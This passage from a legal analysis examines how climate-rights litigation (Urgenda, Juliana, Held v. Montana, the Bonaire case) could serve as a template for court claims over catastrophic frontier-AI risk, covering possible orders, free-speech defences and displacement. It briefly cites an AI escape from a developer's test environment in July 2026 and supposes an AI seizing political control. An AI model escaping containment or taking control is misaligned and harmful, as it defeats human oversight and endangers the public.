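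Even a modest assessment could help a later claimant. If a government concluded that a capability was unacceptable and then let a company release a model with it, the claimant could hold the government to its own standard. The German judges did something similar in *Neubauer* when they measured the Climate Act against the temperature goal it contained. But litigation can take years. The Swiss women made their first request in 2016, and ten years later the Committee was still asking how their government would comply.

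## What a court could order and the rights on the other side

The European Court of Human Rights declared that Switzerland had breached the Convention and left the Swiss government to decide what to do. National courts can often go further, so a claimant has to choose how much to ask for. A stronger order requires the judge to know more and gives developers, patients and governments better reasons to oppose it.

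### From a declaration to a halt

| Order | What the court must know | How to check compliance | Separation-of-powers objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that the state has breached its duty | That the duty exists and the state has fallen short | There is nothing to check except whether officials respond | Weak, though some courts refuse to give rulings with no practical effect |
| Assess the danger and publish the result | That no adequate assessment exists | Experts can read the document and say which hazards it omits | Fairly weak, because officials still choose the policy |
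| Legislate by a deadline | That existing law leaves a serious gap | See whether parliament has passed a law that fills it | Judges may not tell elected members how to vote |
| End state support | Which subsidies, permits or contracts add to the danger | Read public accounts, though some defence contracts are secret | Parliament and government control spending and defence |
| Halt release or training | How dangerous the model is and whether rivals would replace it | Anyone can see a release, but inspectors must look for training | The judge would be making national technology policy |

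A declaration is the easiest order to win, but also the easiest for a defendant to ignore. Bookman, Doyle and colleagues warn in *Let the courts decide?* that people can lose faith in democracy when governments do not carry out climate rulings. Still, a declaration may be all that a court will give. According to the London School of Economics, the Dutch Supreme Court must now decide in the Shell case whether judges can order specific emissions cuts or may only declare a general responsibility to act.

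A deadline works best when the court has leverage over the legislature. In *Neubauer*, the German court was reviewing an existing statute and could have struck it down. Many countries have no statute on frontier AI, so a parliament that missed the deadline would leave developers unregulated. A few courts fill such gaps themselves. In *Vishaka* (1997), India's Supreme Court issued binding rules on sexual harassment at work, which applied until parliament passed a law sixteen years later.

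A claimant challenging public subsidies for data centres could use an argument from the Shell case. An oil field costs a lot to open but little to run, so its owners have a reason to keep producing for decades. Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* suggests that this lock-in effect might justify a ban on new fields. The effect is probably weaker for data centres, because AI chips become outdated within several years, although the buildings and power lines last longer.

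A ban on release would not cover accidents in a developer's own test environment, where the escape of July 2026 began. A ban on training would cover them, but someone would have to enforce it inside data centres. American judges have supervised a technology company closely before. The 2002 judgment in the *Microsoft* competition case created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. Deciding whether a half-trained model is dangerous would be much harder than that committee's work.

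A judge could avoid part of this difficulty with a conditional order that required the developer to pay for independent tests and to stop development if the results crossed a threshold in its own published safety policy. The court would need to know the test results, but not how likely a catastrophe was. The order could refer to the policy as it stood on a particular date, so that the company couldn't escape the order by changing the threshold.

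Claimants can also ask for several orders at once. Phillip Paiement recommends this after the Shell ruling in *Towards a Bundle of Duties* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). He points to Milieudefensie's claim against the bank ING. Milieudefensie wants ING to cut emissions by 48% by 2030, adopt a climate policy, require plans from its large clients and stop financing those that refuse. If the judges rejected the percentage, the other demands could survive. An AI claimant could likewise ask for containment, outside testing and incident reports along with a halt, and could still win some of these if the court refused the halt.

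### Free speech in the United States

An American developer would probably argue that any order restricting its models violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts treat a judge's order as an act of the state, so the company could use this defence even against a private claimant. The state action rule, which stops a claimant from invoking the right to life against a developer, therefore still lets the developer invoke its own rights against the order.

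*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) defends developers on two grounds. It argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. The Supreme Court recognised a right of editorial control for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If the same right covers AI, an order not to train a model would restrict a developer's editorial choices, somewhat as an order not to compile an encyclopaedia would restrict a publisher's.

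The leading recent ruling on computer code concerns Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who was not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). On 12 February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the state in an opinion by Judge Krause (2026). Reuters' *Not all computer code protected as speech* (2026) reports that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, so a company that claims its protection must show that the code is expressive.

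Developers can also take some comfort from this ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says it improved technology companies' chances, because the judges confirmed that the Constitution can protect code and found only that this company had not presented enough facts. In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Constitution covers all communicative code, saying that the appeals courts disagree with one another.

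Model weights are a poor fit for the category of protected expression. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. The program that trains a model has a better claim to protection, but an order against training would only forbid running it on a huge cluster of chips. The developer could still publish and discuss it.

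The speech claim is more persuasive when applied to what a model writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. MarketBeat reports that in May 2025 the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, but let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The case settled before the court resolved whether the output was speech, according to Lyons (2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Lyons thinks that many outputs are protected. The question has come up again in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

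In August 2026 another judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for a child is a "mirror" of the child's interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A claimant could try to extend this reasoning to chatbots, but a chatbot composes new sentences rather than selecting other people's posts, as a feed does.

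Even if training or release counts as speech, a court may still be able to restrict it. Judges are most suspicious of restrictions aimed at a message, so an order based on the danger a model poses, as measured by computing power or the model's ability to break into computers, should face an easier test. That test is still demanding for court orders, because under *Madsen* (1994) an injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. An order to isolate test environments could pass, but the freeze that the California plaintiffs want would also stop more capable models that pose no special danger.

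In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because publishing it could lead to catastrophe. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The precedent supports claimants' legal argument, but it also shows that an order achieves little once other people can do what it forbids.

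### Orders to publish

A duty to publish raises its own speech problem, because forcing a company to publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for compelled speech. The most lenient allows factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, such as many product warnings. Under a stricter test for commercial speech, the law must not demand more than necessary. The strictest test, which laws rarely survive, applies to most other compelled statements.

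The main test case is a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, holding that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. But he applied intermediate scrutiny and said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI has appealed and filed its opening brief in May (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

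A requirement to report on catastrophic risk is harder to defend than a requirement to list training data. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required companies to "opine" on those risks. A developer's estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe is even more clearly an opinion. An order would be safer if it required facts, such as which tests the company ran, the results and which incidents occurred. A claimant could avoid the problem by asking the government to publish its own assessment, since the First Amendment does not protect the government from having to speak.

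The federal government might also support the developer. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on AI discrimination. The company alleges that the law compels speech, among other violations (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

### Business, research and patients

European developers would rely on freedom to conduct a business, freedom of research and the right to property, all of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The German constitution sets no express limit on freedom of research, so only another constitutional value, such as life, can justify restricting it. Judges usually ask whether a restriction would help to achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Rules on containment would be likely to pass all three tests, but a halt would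 be hard to justify under the second unless the claimant showed that no available safeguard was good enough.

The interests of patients may move a judge more than those of shareholders. If more capable AI would help researchers find a cancer treatment two years sooner, a two-year halt would lead to the deaths of people whom the earlier treatment would have saved. The right to life covers these patients too, and they are already ill, whereas the catastrophe might never happen. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. Students, disabled people and small businesses could also tell the court what they would lose from a halt.

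Claimants can reply that the treatment, like the danger, is a forecast. Patients could continue to use existing models, so a court should ask for evidence of what the next one would add, just as it asks for evidence of danger. The judge could also exempt medical research from the order. This would meet much of the objection, though a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing pathogens.

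### National security

Governments would say they need frontier models to find weaknesses in their own computer systems, analyse intelligence and keep up with hostile states. If a court stopped domestic developers while a rival state continued, the loss might be irreversible. Judges cannot easily test this claim because much of the evidence is secret, and they usually defer to the government on defence.

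In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar in training off California. Environmental groups said the sonar harmed whales, but the court held that the public interest in a well-trained navy outweighed any such harm. It also said that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

A claimant could answer that losing control of an AI system would endanger national security as much as falling behind would. An exemption for military work might make an order acceptable to a judge, but the order would then not cover some of the systems most likely to be dangerous.

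### Whether the work would move elsewhere

On appeal in *Urgenda*, the Dutch State argued without success that strict climate rules would drive companies abroad. Six years later, the same court accepted a similar argument from Shell. The two rulings seem contradictory to Paiement. The Dutch Supreme Court may settle the point in the Shell case, where the law firm Loyens & Loeff says the appeal concerns how judges should assess effectiveness and causation.

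One difference between the cases is that the State failed to prove the point in *Urgenda*, while the claimants failed to prove it in the Shell case. Evidence about how AI developers would react will probably be inconclusive too, so whoever has to prove the effect is likely to lose. In American federal courts the claimant has to prove it, as Hunt's case shows.

Displacement can also be partial. The claimants' experts in the Shell case cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for each unit the country did not produce. Other producers would replace the remaining 40–80%. The Hague Court of Appeal did not apply these figures to Shell, because they concerned a whole country's production rather than one company's sales. It also found the claim that an order would discourage other investors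 too speculative.

For climate change, even 20% of the intended cut is worth having. For AI, it also matters whether the developers who take over are more careful or less. Suppose a court halts one company, its rivals take over a share *s* of its work, and that work is *k* times as dangerous in their hands. The fraction of the original risk that remains is roughly:

*s* × *k*

If rivals take over 60% of the work and are one and a half times as dangerous, 90% of the risk remains. If they are twice as dangerous, the order raises the risk to 120% of its original level. In climate cases this ratio of danger, *k*, is usually close to 1, though it can be higher when a factory that loses its gas supplier switches to coal.

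Nobody can measure *s* or *k* for AI developers. The calculation also leaves out how rivals would respond to a halt. They might slow down once a leader had stopped, or hurry to take its place.

### When a halt would lower the risk

A halt would reduce the risk if it covered most of the developers able to build the next model and the others could not easily catch up. They might lack advanced chips, for example, or depend on copying the leaders' methods. A halt would also help if the company that stopped was much more careless than its rivals.

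If every leading developer stopped for two years and then resumed with the same safeguards, the halt would mainly delay the risk. People would still be in less danger during those years, and researchers and legislators could use the time. But chips would keep improving, and companies could stockpile them. The first training run after the halt might then be a bigger jump than any before it, with fewer warning signs.

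If a court stopped one company while equally careful competitors had similar models, the risk would only shift to those competitors. Suing several developers together, as the California plaintiffs did, makes that shift less likely.

A court-ordered halt could increase the risk if more careless companies overtook the one that stopped, or if that company moved to a country with weaker supervision. Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022. In *Notes of the Oral Arguments*, Fruytier and Cox (2026) told the Dutch Supreme Court that multinationals can relocate fairly easily and that states therefore struggle to regulate them. They argued that this was a reason to hold companies responsible under Dutch liability law, but a national court has much the same difficulty as a national regulator. An AI developer could move its head office as easily as Shell did, but moving its training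 would take longer because it would need new data centres, a large power supply and permission to export the chips.

Displacement is a much weaker objection to an order for safeguards. A developer that must isolate its test environments and report escapes can keep training models, so its rivals gain little and it has little reason to leave. The same is true of orders that make a government protect hospitals and power grids.

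## Courts in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, so American courts could do the most to change their conduct. But the US Constitution offers claimants much less than European human rights law does, and federal courts have dismissed the main climate rights cases without a trial. Young claimants have done better in state courts, relying on state constitutions that expressly protect the environment.

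### No general duty to protect

The main obstacle to a federal claim is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Over two years, a Wisconsin county received repeated reports that Randy DeShaney was beating his son, Joshua. A caseworker visited the home, recorded suspicious injuries and left the boy there. In March 1984, DeShaney beat Joshua, then four, causing permanent brain damage.

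In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), Joshua DeShaney and his mother argued that the county had deprived him of liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court rejected their claim by six votes to three. The majority read the Due Process Clause as a limit on what the state may do, and held that failing to protect someone from private violence does not breach it. The county knew more about the danger to Joshua than the London police knew about the danger to Ahmet Osman. Under the European Court of Human Rights' approach, that knowledge could have created a duty to act, but it created no such duty under the US Constitution.

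An AI developer is a private party, as Joshua's father was in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County*, so the state generally has no duty to protect people from it, and most European claims rest on that duty. The state must protect people it holds in custody, such as prisoners, but this exception would not help the public. A more promising exception applies when officials' own actions create or worsen a private danger. Many federal appeals courts have inferred that officials can be liable in such cases, because the *DeShaney* majority remarked that the county "played no part" in creating the danger and did nothing to make Joshua more vulnerable.

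A claimant could point to federal contracts with AI developers or to federal land offered for data centres. But courts usually require a danger to particular people. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a murder by a parolee, partly because the parole board did not know that the victim faced more danger than anyone else.

The exception would fit better if Congress cancelled state AI safety laws without replacing them. The majority in *DeShaney* stressed that the county had left Joshua no worse off than if it had never acted, whereas people who lost existing safeguards would be worse off. Justice Brennan's dissent also supports this argument, because he wrote that a state is responsible for the result if it cuts off other sources of help and then refuses to help. Judges would still hesitate to treat an ordinary act of Congress as a deprivation of life.

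### *Juliana v. United States*

Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual cases and disputes. The standing rules that defeated Hunt come from this limit, and they also ended the best-known American climate rights case.

Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in Oregon in August 2015. They claimed a due process right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life" and asked for a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The trial judge recognised the right and accepted that the government might have created the danger. The Supreme Court twice declined to stop the case but called the breadth of the claims "striking".

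In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed *Juliana v. United States* by two votes to one. The ruling matters for AI because the court covers California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. The judges accepted that at least some of the claimants had suffered a personal injury. One had left her home because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly fled floods. These injuries counted even though many other people suffered too.

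The judges also found enough evidence of causation for a trial. The United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters.

The claimants lost on redressability. Their own experts said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not stop the warming, and that the country needed to transform its energy system. The majority doubted that the order the claimants sought would reduce their injuries enough. It also held that a federal court had no power to order such a transformation, because a judge would have to spend decades deciding whether the government's plan was good enough.

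In *Juliana v. United States*, the claimants' experts said that the atmosphere should contain no more than 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The majority replied that this figure did not show how a court could achieve that level. In *Urgenda*, by contrast, the Dutch judges set a target and left the method to the government. A risk budget for AI would therefore help claimants less in an American federal court than in a Dutch one.

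The dissenting judge wanted to protect the country's survival as a constitutional principle. The majority answered that all citizens would feel the "dissolution of the Republic" equally, so nobody would have the personal injury that standing requires. A government would quote this passage against a claim about extinction. The claimant could answer that death is personal however many other people die, and that the majority accepted widely shared injuries in the same opinion. This is a good answer, but the claimant would still have to show that the death was imminent and that the court order they sought would make it less likely.

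After the 2020 ruling, the claimants dropped the request for a plan and asked only for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. The trial judge let them continue, but in May 2024 the Ninth Circuit (2024) told her to dismiss the case without giving them another chance to amend their complaint. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in March 2025. The Justice Department (2025) welcomed the end of a "long saga", which had lasted nearly ten years without a trial.

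### *Lighthiser v. Trump*

The next major case challenged specific decisions. In May 2025, twenty-two young people sued over three executive orders in which President Trump promoted fossil fuels. Unlike the claimants in *Juliana*, they testified in court, at a two-day hearing in September. The judge dismissed the case in October, although according to their lawyers at Public Justice (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that climate change was harming them.

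On 2 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Lighthiser v. Trump*. It held that the link between the claimants' alleged injury and the executive orders was too speculative, because federal agencies might have taken the same decisions under other laws. It did not decide whether the injury itself was sufficient. The order the claimants wanted would also have required a judge to work out, for each of hundreds of present and future decisions, whether officials were secretly relying on the executive orders. A declaration alone would not have reduced the harm.

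On 10 August, the full court refused to rehear the case (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*). Public Justice calls the ruling the first by a federal appeals court to deny that courts have the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. That overstates the ruling's reach, since the judges relied heavily on the weak causal link and the breadth of this particular request. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it shows how judges would probably treat a suit against a president's general policy of promoting AI.

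Some of the same claimants have now brought a much narrower case. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that twenty-one people aged 1 to 27 filed *Lighthiser v. EPA* on 16 November, challenging only the environmental agency's repeal of most of a 2024 rule on power plant emissions. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, lets people challenge such decisions directly in an appeals court.

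Someone suing over AI could not easily challenge the repeal of a federal safety rule, because the federal government has no binding safety rule for frontier models. If Congress adopted one, its repeal would give claimants a specific decision to challenge.

### *Held v. Montana*

Montana's constitution gives people a right to a "clean and healthful environment" and requires the legislature to protect the "environmental life support system". Sixteen young people relied on these clauses when they sued the state in 2020.

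The claimants mainly challenged a limit in the Montana Environmental Policy Act, which requires officials to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. As amended in 2023, the act provided that a review "may not include an evaluation of greenhouse gas emissions", with few exceptions. The trial took place in June 2023, with 27 witnesses and 172 exhibits according to Spencer Fane's *Montana’s Climate Change Lawsuit*. In August, Judge Kathy Seeley found that climate change was already harming the claimants and that the state's actions contributed to it, and she struck down the limit.

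The Montana Supreme Court (2024) upheld the trial judge's decision in December 2024 by six votes to one, holding that the right to a healthful environment includes a stable climate. The state had argued that the young people suffered no more than the general public. That argument might have worked in federal court, but The Spokesman-Review reports that the Montana judges rejected it. For the Generations' *Held v. State of Montana, MT Supreme Court ruling* (2024) emphasises that people can invoke the right before environmental harm happens, because the protection is "anticipatory and preventative".

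This would help an AI claimant, whose case is about preventing future harm. But the facts in *Held* were unusually easy to prove. The state did not seriously dispute the evidence of climate damage and, according to University College Cork's *Held v. Montana*, did not defend the constitutionality of part of the challenged law on appeal. A state defending an AI case could call respected scientists who doubt that extinction is a realistic danger.

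The remedy was also modest. The trial judgment, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, records that the claimants originally asked for a statewide account of emissions and a court-supervised plan to cut them. The judge removed both requests before the trial. Under the final ruling, officials can no longer rely on the legislature's instruction to ignore greenhouse gases, but they do not have to refuse permits or meet an emissions target.

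The closest AI equivalent would be a law that stopped officials from examining or limiting AI risks. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is a little like this, since it allows the state to restrict private use of computing resources only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest, so the act is a poor target for a legal challenge.

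### Environmental rights in other states

Hawaii, Pennsylvania and New York also protect the environment in their constitutions, but the clauses differ in ways that matter for an AI claim.

| State | What the clause protects | Whom it binds | Main difficulty for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | A clean and healthful environment | The state and "each person" | The danger must be environmental |
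| Hawaii | A clean and healthful environment, as environmental laws define it | "Any party, public or private" | The claimant needs a suitable environmental law |
| Pennsylvania | Clean air, pure water and the environment's natural and historic values | The state, as trustee of public natural resources | The trust covers natural resources, not safety in general |
| New York | Clean air and water, and a healthful environment | The text does not say | Courts may refuse to order action against a private company |

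Hawaii's clause is the most useful against a developer because it avoids the problem that ended Hunt's public trust claim. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the right in this clause includes a life-sustaining climate. But that right depends on laws about environmental quality, and Hawaii has no such law on AI models.

Pennsylvania law comes closest to a European duty to protect. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the state must prevent damage to public natural resources, including damage by private parties. New York voters added an environmental rights clause to their constitution in 2021, but an appeals court read it more narrowly in 2024, when it dismissed a claim that would have forced the state to act against a privately run landfill. A New York court could use similar reasoning to refuse to make the state restrain an AI developer.

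### Whether AI risk is environmental

In applying the right to a healthful environment, judges are likely to ask whether the danger would reach people through air, water, land or the climate. An engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on a water system might qualify, but an AI taking political control would not. Judges are less likely to accept the broader argument that an environment is not healthful if a machine might kill everyone in it, because that reading would extend the right to almost any danger, including war and crime.

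A US Supreme Court case about nuclear power suggests another difficulty. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, residents said that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health because they feared another accident. In *Metropolitan Edison* (1983), the court held that federal environmental law did not require regulators to consider this harm, because the risk of an accident was not itself an effect on the physical environment. State judges need not follow that ruling when they interpret their own constitutions, and the Montana court's preventive approach gives them a reason to depart from it.

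Data centres are much easier to challenge in court than the models trained in them. They can draw large amounts of electricity and water, and some use gas turbines that pollute the air nearby. Residents could challenge a permit with ordinary evidence about emissions and health. But if they won, the developer could switch to solar power and batteries and train the same model. To challenge the model itself, residents would have to persuade the court that reviewing a building includes reviewing the software that runs inside it.

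The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of a similar question in *Seven County* (2025), holding that federal officials could approve a railway in Utah without studying the oil drilling and refining it would encourage. That case also concerned a federal statute, so a state constitution could require more.

### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. The department has since joined xAI's suit against Colorado. But as of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have passed a general override, and New York and Illinois are preparing to bring new laws into force in January.

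An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so it would not block a claim under a state constitution. A valid federal statute could, because the US Constitution places federal law above state law, including state constitutions. Which claims survived would depend on the statute's wording. A ban on state regulation of AI models might stop a court from ordering safeguards during training but leave a pollution claim against a data centre intact. Under the 2025 order, the proposed federal law should largely leave state rules on data centre infrastructure in place. Congress could not remove a claim under the federal Constitution this way, but such a claim is already weak under *DeShaney*.

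Courts can also find that federal law bars a state claim even if Congress has not explicitly said so. In *Suncor v. Boulder*, oil companies argue that federal law bars a Colorado community from seeking climate damages in state court. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that most justices seemed doubtful about Boulder's case at the 5 October hearing. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open.

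If the companies win because global emissions are a national and international matter, AI developers will argue the same about their models. Their argument would be weaker in one respect, because Congress has regulated air pollution in detail for decades but has passed no comparable law on frontier AI.

### The claim with the fewest obstacles

A suit in Montana state court challenging the state's approval of a particular data centre over pollution would face fewer obstacles than any other American rights-based suit related to AI. The defendant would be a government, federal standing rules would not apply, and the court could cancel or reconsider one permit without supervising an industry. The claimant could prove the harm without predicting what future models will do. A similar suit is possible in Hawaii if the project breaches one of the state's environmental laws.

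This suit might delay the addition of some computing capacity, but it would do little about catastrophic risk. A rights-based claim aimed at that risk would have its best chance if a state passed a law forbidding officials to consider AI dangers when they approved a project. The claimant could then ask the court to strike down the law, as in *Held*, without proposing an acceptable level of risk. The claimant would still need to show an environmental danger, for example that a model could help someone release a pathogen. Until a state passes such a law, claimants who want an order about the models themselves have a stronger basis in statutes like the one behind the California complaint than in any American constitution.

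## Courts in Europe, Latin America and Asia

Outside the United States, many constitutions and human rights treaties oblige governments to protect people from dangers created by private actors. Someone deciding where to sue would need to know whether the courts enforce that duty, who may bring a case, and how strictly judges review claims that a government has done too little. They would also need to know whether the country has a developer or supplier that its government could control.

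| Country | Duty to protect people from private actors | Who may sue | Review of government inaction | Developers and key suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, under the European Convention | People affected, and foundations or associations that represent them | Fairly strict if the state has accepted a standard | ASML |
| Germany | Yes, under the constitution | People personally affected | Lenient: only an evident failure counts | Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML |
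| United Kingdom | Yes, but judges cannot enforce it by requiring a new law | Victims in human rights claims; campaign groups in other judicial reviews | Lenient unless a statute sets a duty | Google DeepMind |
| France | Yes, under the Convention and French case law | People and associations with an interest | Moderate: judges enforce rules but do not design policy | Mistral, which trails the leaders |
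| Colombia | Yes, and sometimes directly against companies | Anyone | Strict, with detailed orders | None |
| India | Yes, under the right to life | Anyone acting in the public interest | Strict on pollution, lenient on national technology policy | No leading developer, but a very large market |
| Pakistan | Yes, under the right to life | People affected, interpreted broadly | Strict if the government ignores its own policy | None |
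| South Korea | Yes, under the constitution | People personally affected | Asks whether protection falls below a minimum | Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips |

### Collective actions in the Netherlands

Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must set it aside if it conflicts with a binding treaty. This gives the European Convention on Human Rights more force in Dutch courts than the constitution's bill of rights, which is why *Urgenda* relied on the Convention.

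In the Netherlands, a foundation or association can bring a collective action for people with similar interests. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the law that has governed these actions since 2020. A claim can target companies as well as the government and can concern a public interest instead of money. Organisations without a commercial purpose face a lighter admissibility test, but they cannot claim damages. Claimants filed 95 collective actions between January 2020 and April 2025. Of the 26 main proceedings that had finished, 73% had used the lighter test.

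Even under that test, an organisation must show that it represents the people it speaks for. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in a privacy suit against Oracle and Salesforce that an appeal court had set this requirement too low, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026). La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) concludes that a group now needs genuine support from the people it represents. That suit sought damages, so judges may require less support in a public interest case. But the official evaluation of the Dutch class action act recommends testing whether public interest groups sufficiently represent the general public, according to Clifford Chance's *Evaluation report Dutch class action act published* (2025).

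An AI safety foundation could struggle to meet that test, because many Dutch people use AI every day and would not want a court to stop its development. The foundation could more easily claim to speak for the public if it asked for rules on containment instead.

### The Bonaire judgment

Bonaire is a Dutch island in the Caribbean with about 26,000 inhabitants. Greenpeace Netherlands sued the State on their behalf, arguing that the State was cutting emissions too slowly and doing too little to prepare the island for climate change. On 28 January 2026 The Hague District Court (2026) found that the State had breached the residents' right to private and family life and had discriminated against them.

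The court did not apply the right to life. It accepted that the sea would probably cover significant parts of Bonaire within twenty-five years, but held that this was not an acute threat to the lives of the inhabitants in general. A long-term risk to life and well-being was enough for the right to private and family life to apply. The court read the right to life more narrowly than the Supreme Court did in *Urgenda*, which applied it to harm that was decades away. A Dutch claimant worried about AI would be wise to plead both rights.

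In Greenpeace's case over Bonaire, the burden of proof on causation fell on the Dutch State rather than on Greenpeace. The judges read *KlimaSeniorinnen* as establishing a causal link between a state's failure to tackle climate change and certain known kinds of harm, and they presumed that link unless the State could disprove it. They based this presumption on decades of agreed science and on governments' repeated acceptance of it. Claimants suing over AI could not rely on the same presumption today, so they would have to prove causation in the ordinary way.

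To decide what the State owed, the judges looked at what governments had agreed at UN climate conferences. They concluded that developed countries must cut emissions by at least 43% between 2019 and 2030 and reach net zero by about 2050. Dutch policy fell short in several ways:

- The Climate Act made the 2030 target an aim, not a binding obligation.
- Both sides agreed that the State had less than a 5% chance of meeting that target.
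- There was no coherent set of measures for 2030 to 2050.
- The State had not clearly quantified the emissions it still allowed itself, although its own finance ministry had warned in 2023 that the national carbon budget would run out within two years.

The discrimination finding concerned protection against the effects of warming. The European part of the Netherlands had an integrated adaptation policy in 2016. Ten years later Bonaire still had no plan, although the State had known since the early 1990s that the island would suffer sooner. This finding has little bearing on a danger that threatens everyone equally, but it could matter if a government protected hospitals on the mainland against AI-assisted attacks and neglected those on its islands.

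The court gave the State eighteen months to put binding economy-wide targets into law, with interim targets up to 2050, and to disclose its remaining emission allowance. The State must also have an adaptation plan for Bonaire in operation by 2030. The judges refused to order the faster cuts Greenpeace wanted, because a Dutch court may not dictate the specific content of legislation where the State has discretion. They also refused to order a national carbon budget, because UN agreements and *KlimaSeniorinnen* let a state choose how to quantify its emissions.

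In Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt point out that the court found the existing targets inadequate without saying what adequate ones would be. Scientific uncertainty about the right figure therefore mattered little, whereas it had defeated much of the claim against Shell. This approach is attractive for an AI claimant, who has no figure to offer. The same court could order the State to put a limit on catastrophic risk into law and let parliament decide what it should be.

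But the judges could call the Dutch targets inadequate only because they had the UN's 43% figure to compare them with. De Jong and van Asselt criticise even this comparison, because they think the court treated the figure too much like a treaty obligation. It comes from a conference decision that is not legally binding, in which governments merely "recognize" what limiting warming requires.

If higher courts accept that reasoning, governments' declarations about AI become more useful to claimants. The Netherlands signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other governments promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any such thresholds. A claimant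 could argue that the State accepted the need for a limit and then failed to set one. The State would answer that a promise to discuss thresholds differs greatly from an agreed percentage.

The government appealed in April. It said it had "compelling legal reasons" (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026). One of its objections concerned international agreements on aviation and shipping (BES-Reporter, *State appeals court ruling in Bonaire climate case*). The District Court had made its orders enforceable during an appeal, but in July the broadcaster NOS found that the government was not taking measures to comply (Quell, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*, 2026).

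On 24 November the Court of Appeal largely refused to suspend the orders, so the deadline for the new targets remains 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). The court exempted international aviation and shipping, partly because Greenpeace had never asked for an order covering them (Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026)). The appeal continues, and on 4 December the government wrote to parliament about the next steps (1848.nl's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026)).

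De Jong and van Asselt worry that if governments stop obeying such rulings, courts may respond with more intrusive orders, which would give politicians more reason to attack the courts. Some Dutch politicians already want to make it harder for organisations to sue the State. Chris Stoffer, who leads a small Christian party, has proposed such a restriction, but in one survey more than 80% of Dutch people said organisations should be able to sue a government that breaks the law (Joop's *Rechtse partijen willen kritische ngo’s het liefst aan banden leggen*).

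### Belgium and Austria

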